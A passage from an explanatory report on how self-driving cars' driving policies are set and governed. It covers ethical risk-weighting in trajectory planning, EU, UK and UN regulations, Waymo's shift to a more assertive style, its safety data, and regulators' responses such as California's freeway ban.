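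Researchers at the Technical University of Munich proposed such a formula in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their software estimates every person's risk on each of many possible paths for the next few seconds, then compares the paths using five principles: minimise total risk, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, account for who is responsible for the danger, and keep each person's risk below a maximum acceptable level.

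These principles often conflict, so the software needs a weight for each. An invented example with three of the principles shows how much the car's choice depends on the weights. The car can pass a cyclist on any of three paths. The figures are risks of death per million passes.

| | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total | Difference | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
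| Path B | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Path C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |

Path A has the lowest total risk, path B is best for whoever is worst off, and path C is the most equal. If the car adds the last three columns with equal weights, the scores are 15 for A, 12 for B and 13.5 for C, and it takes B, which has the lowest score. If the total counts ten times as much as each of the other two, the scores are 69, 70.5 and 94.5, and the car takes A. If the difference counts three times as much as each of the other two, the scores are 23, 15 and 13.5, and it takes C.

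Choosing C would be a mistake, since both people are safer on B. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. A designer could avoid the problem by discarding any path that is worse for everyone than another available path. Reasonable people could still disagree about whether to choose A or B. Compared with A, B makes the cyclist safer by 1 in a million and the passenger less safe by 1.5 in a million. The German rules don't clearly favour either path, because both sets of weights ignore personal characteristics and count the passenger and the cyclist by the same standard.

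The Munich researchers chose the weights for their own tests. This is reasonable in an experiment, but if a manufacturer did the same for a real car, its engineers would be making a decision that affects everyone on the road. The principle of responsibility also needs public debate. It gives less protection to someone who caused the danger, for instance by running a red light. That may be fair to a reckless driver, but it seems much harsher on a child who runs after a ball.

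Social choice seems more useful here than in deciding whether old people should die first. A public body could exclude weightings that violate anyone's rights, test the rest in simulation, and show a representative group the effects of each policy before asking it to choose. The authorities could then check the results against the records of crashes, near misses and unplanned swerves that the Road Traffic Act already requires owners of driverless vehicles to store and hand over on request.

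### European, British and United Nations rules

A group of 14 experts appointed by the European Commission addressed some of the same questions in a 2020 report. Fossa lists the report's eight principles, which include personal autonomy, justice, solidarity and inclusive deliberation. The experts paid more attention than the German commission to how ordinary driving distributes risk. They recommended that automated cars help reduce the unequal danger faced by vulnerable road users, and the Munich researchers designed their planner to follow the report's recommendations. The experts also wanted to promote user choice. But respecting a passenger's autonomy can conflict with protecting a cyclist, so even with a list of principles, someone still has to decide between them.

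The European Union's binding rules are closer to Germany's. Its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles bans cars from weighting people's lives by personal characteristics or prioritizing occupants' lives over the lives of people outside. Cars should also take account of road users' vulnerability when trying to avoid or soften a collision. This need not conflict with the ban on using personal characteristics if the car considers that someone is on a bicycle but ignores that the person is frail. The regulation has no rule about the number of people at risk. It also leaves manufacturers to define criteria for acceptable remaining risk, taking account of crash data and the performance of carefully driven vehicles.

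So far, manufacturers have been able to register only 1,500 vehicles of each type a year in the EU under this scheme. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* began to lift that limit, starting with cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. The ethical requirements stayed the same.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads to become safer overall. This standard is easy to understand, but it concerns the level of safety more than how that safety is shared. Suppose careful human drivers would kill ten passengers and ten pedestrians over a certain distance. A fleet that killed two passengers and ten pedestrians would reduce total deaths from 20 to 12, and so would one that killed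 six of each, but all the benefit of the first fleet would go to passengers. The Act's general standard does not address this difference, though the safety principles could.

The Act requires ministers to consult organisations that represent road users, among others, before they issue the principles. The Department for Transport invited evidence from the public and industry between June and September 2025. The government has been aiming to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. A call for evidence lets a cyclist or a disability group explain a problem that the department has overlooked. It also favours organisations with the time and staff to reply, and the department does not have to follow the majority.

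The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the two regulations as the start of a framework that will have to evolve. One of them, Regulation 185, covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some lighter vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the rules take effect in January 2027.

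These rules require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers also need a company-wide system for managing safety, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains. The rules aim to spare manufacturers from having to meet different requirements in different countries, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

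Governments negotiate such rules in a UN forum, where industry and other organisations can also take part. A working party reviewed the draft circulated in April 2026 and proposed the changes that went into the final version. Ordinary road users can influence this process mainly through their own governments and don't vote directly on questions such as how much room a car should give a bicycle.

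## Waymo: one company's policy for a whole fleet

Under rules like Germany's, the maker of a driverless car still writes most of its driving policy. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, does this for thousands of robotaxis. Riders choose where to go, and Waymo's software decides how fast to drive, when to merge and how much room to leave a cyclist. Tesla lets drivers pick a driving profile, but a Waymo rider who dislikes the driving can only complain or take another taxi.

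### A more assertive style

Waymo's cars have had a reputation for caution. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* quotes a blogger who found that the cars paused longer than necessary at stop signs and were quick to let pedestrians cross. Another passenger, after 130 hours of rides, liked the smooth driving but said trips often took longer.

The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reported in December that this was changing. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco, with its busy streets, and that cars become disruptive when they are too passive. According to electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025), passengers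 noticed that the cars hesitated less, passed obstacles more closely and overtook sooner. Reporters also documented illegal U-turns, hard acceleration at pedestrian crossings and rolling stops, a behavior Tesla had to remove from its own software in 2022.

Two San Franciscans reacted differently to the change. Human Progress' *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* quotes Jennifer Jeffries, a frequent rider who used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because they weren't agile enough. One had left her stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now takes them downtown without hesitation. A pedestrian named Schreiber told The Wall Street Journal he was surprised when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he walked past the front of it. He guessed correctly that Waymo had made the software more aggressive.

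Jeffries could show her dissatisfaction by not riding, which cost Waymo fares and gave it a commercial reason to change. Schreiber wasn't a customer on that occasion, so his discomfort didn't affect Waymo unless he complained or a journalist wrote about it.

Ludwick's argument is still good, because a car that hesitates too long delays the people behind it as well as its own passengers. In the earlier merging game, a car that always yields also weakens the convention about who goes first. These are reasons for a car to go when its turn comes, but they don't justify an illegal U-turn.

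### Reasons experts would weigh

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 specialists, 12 from academia and six from industry, what an automated car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. The researchers sorted the answers into 13 categories, including safety, obeying the law, fairness, efficiency, comfort, local customs and emissions. Two categories, handing back control and keeping the driver alert, don't apply to a robotaxi.

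Some of the experts' reasons support Waymo's change. One warned that unnecessary stops and excessive yielding disrupt traffic, and another pointed out that a car accepting no risk might never move. Others are reasons for restraint. One expert thought cars must avoid actions that look threatening, which Schreiber's car arguably failed to do, and another wanted cars to give pedestrians the same consideration as passengers. One expert also suggested adapting driving style to each passenger's preferences.

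The experts then watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The other lane is empty, but the car can't see a safe place to pass, and a solid double yellow line forbids crossing. The passenger has an important meeting. If the car would otherwise do 30 mph, each mile behind the cyclist adds two minutes to the trip.

Several experts predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist, mostly because its makers had programmed it to obey the law. Only one, the group's specialist in the law on automated vehicles, thought it should stay behind. At least six thought it should cross the line and overtake. They argued that waiting would hold up traffic, frustrate passengers and make the cyclist uneasy about the car behind. Experts cited safety in favour of both actions, since overtaking is risky but so is a growing queue of impatient drivers.

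Suryana and colleagues derived three guidelines from these answers. Safety always comes first. If strictly obeying the law would obstruct legitimate aims such as comfort or efficiency, the car should do what is practical, provided that safety is "fully maintained". Obeying the law remains the default, with carefully limited exceptions.

Under these guidelines, a car could probably cross a line to get around a double-parked van on an empty street. A rolling stop is harder to justify, because it saves only a second or two and is safe only if the car has detected everyone nearby. The guidelines also leave open the hardest decision, which is how much risk a car may add. Overtaking a cyclist always adds some, so "fully maintained" either forbids overtaking or permits a small amount of risk that someone has to specify.

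In the interviews, the researchers asked the experts to rank the passenger, the cyclist and the road policymaker by how much their intentions should count, but left the answers for a later paper. Their list of reasons can therefore help a company check whether it has overlooked one, but it doesn't supply the weights a driving policy needs. The list also comes from specialists, and the people who share the road with the cars might rank the reasons differently.

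### The safety record

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. It covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to the end of June 2026. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 expected for human drivers. The totals in the first row of the table follow from those rates.

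| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo counts every crash in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault, using the reports it must file with NHTSA. It calculates the rate for human drivers from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human rate because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that last correction, the reduction would be smaller but still about 74 per cent.

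Waymo has an interest in a good result, so independent studies are important. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes that people would typically report to the police. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* gives the institute's results by city. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies count different things, since many crashes that people report injure nobody, but the gap is large enough that the 82 per cent should be treated as a rough figure. The evidence that Waymo's cars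 are safer overall is still strong.

The more assertive style doesn't seem to have undone this. An earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles by Waymo (2025) found 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer with cyclists. Nearly four fifths of the miles in the newer analysis were driven after that analysis, and both figures have improved slightly. A large increase in such crashes would probably have been visible, but a small one might not be, because the totals combine miles from before and after the change and include only nine crashes with cyclists.

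The record shows that a single company's policy can be much safer than the mixture of policies that human drivers follow. Pedestrians and cyclists have also benefited, although they had no part in choosing the policy. This is some reassurance, because Waymo's paying customers are all passengers and the company might otherwise favor them over people outside the car.

However, the benefits may not be equal for everyone. Waymo reports that crashes in which its own car's airbags opened were 95 per cent less common than for human drivers. Subtracting these from all airbag crashes leaves those in which only somebody else's airbags opened. These happened 0.24 times per million miles for Waymo and 0.55 times for human drivers, a reduction of 56 per cent. The smaller reduction may not be Waymo's fault, because a driver who runs into the back of a Waymo can set off their own airbags. But it is a reason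 to publish who was hurt as well as the number of crashes.

The comparison with human drivers also can't show whether Waymo has chosen the best policy, because it leaves out the other ways Waymo could have programmed its cars. Suppose a more assertive version would have 0.80 injury crashes per million miles and save a minute on every five-mile trip. Waymo could still advertise 79 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Over 271 million miles, that version would cause about 35 more injury crashes than the current one and save riders about 900,000 hours, or nearly three years per additional crash. Many of the injuries could be to people outside the car, who wouldn't benefit from the time saved.

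### Complaints, recalls and regulators

People outside Waymo's cars have influenced its policy mostly by reporting what went wrong. MotorBiscuit reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymos that allegedly drove around stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop signs. Schools in Austin reported 19 violations. Waymo said it could fix the problem with a software update and recalled the software in December 2025. A school district could collect and pass on cases for the children at risk, who couldn't complain effectively themselves.

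EVMagz's *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style, Confirmed by Alphabet Unit* reports that police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket, because state law required a human driver to receive it. A law due to take effect in July 2026 makes the company answerable for such violations. Under rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), police can send the company a notice of noncompliance. A notice can change more driving than a ticket given to one person, because the company can correct every car in its fleet.

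The same rules, which the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026 after public comment, let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars. Companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of receiving notice. The DMV can restrict a fleet's size, speed and location, or the weather in which it operates. City officials can therefore use these rules to keep Waymos away from a fire, but not to set how closely the cars pass cyclists.

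The DMV used its powers in November, after Waymos drove into active freeway construction zones for the second time that year. The first time was on 18 May. Waymo paused its freeway rides and in June recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis, according to a TechCrunch report cited in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported that the company began to restore the rides in late July. In November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back traffic.

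On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). According to KQED, the bar will remain until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The bar applies only in California, but by 18 November Waymo had stopped freeway rides in every area that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). One state regulator's decision thus led to a change for riders in three other states.

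The bar doesn't contradict Waymo's safety record, because the human benchmark in that comparison leaves out freeways. Analysts also caution that the data come only from urban roads Waymo had mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). A car can handle ordinary intersections very well and still endanger road workers in a situation its developers handled badly.

### The same mistake in every car

Three cars entering one closure illustrates the main technical risk of a uniform policy, which is that many cars can make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 human drivers approach a badly marked closure, and each has a 1 per cent chance of driving in by mistake. On average ten will do so, and the number will almost always be between three and 20. Now suppose 1,000 cars share the same software, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it misreads this kind of closure. The average is still ten cars, but 99 times in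 100 none drives in, and once in 100 they all do unless somebody stops them. Real cars approach from different positions and in different traffic, so their errors won't coincide this perfectly. But the danger may not show up in average crash rates until the rare case occurs.

A shared policy also means that one correction can reach every car, which would be impossible with human drivers. But a correction can fail and leave the whole fleet with the fault, as the return of the construction-zone problem in November shows. A company can reduce this risk by trying each update on a small part of the fleet first, though the cars will be less uniform for a while.

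Because every Waymo drives alike, people can also learn what to expect from one. Some drivers exploit this, like the woman in Austin who told InsideEVs that she regularly cuts Waymos off. A more assertive policy may discourage them. But when Waymo changes the policy, people have to relearn what to expect, and until they do, a pedestrian who expects the car to wait may be in danger. Announcing significant changes in advance would help, especially in a city where people meet these cars every day.

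Advance notice would also give people a chance to object. Outside pressure works best when a car breaks a law or creates a recognised hazard, because police officers, school districts and regulators can document it. Legal driving behaviour that makes walking or cycling less pleasant is much harder to challenge. If every Waymo passed cyclists 20 centimetres closer but stayed within the law, the change would affect thousands of people, but no single pass would justify a complaint. Waymo could ask a representative group of local road users about such changes before making them.
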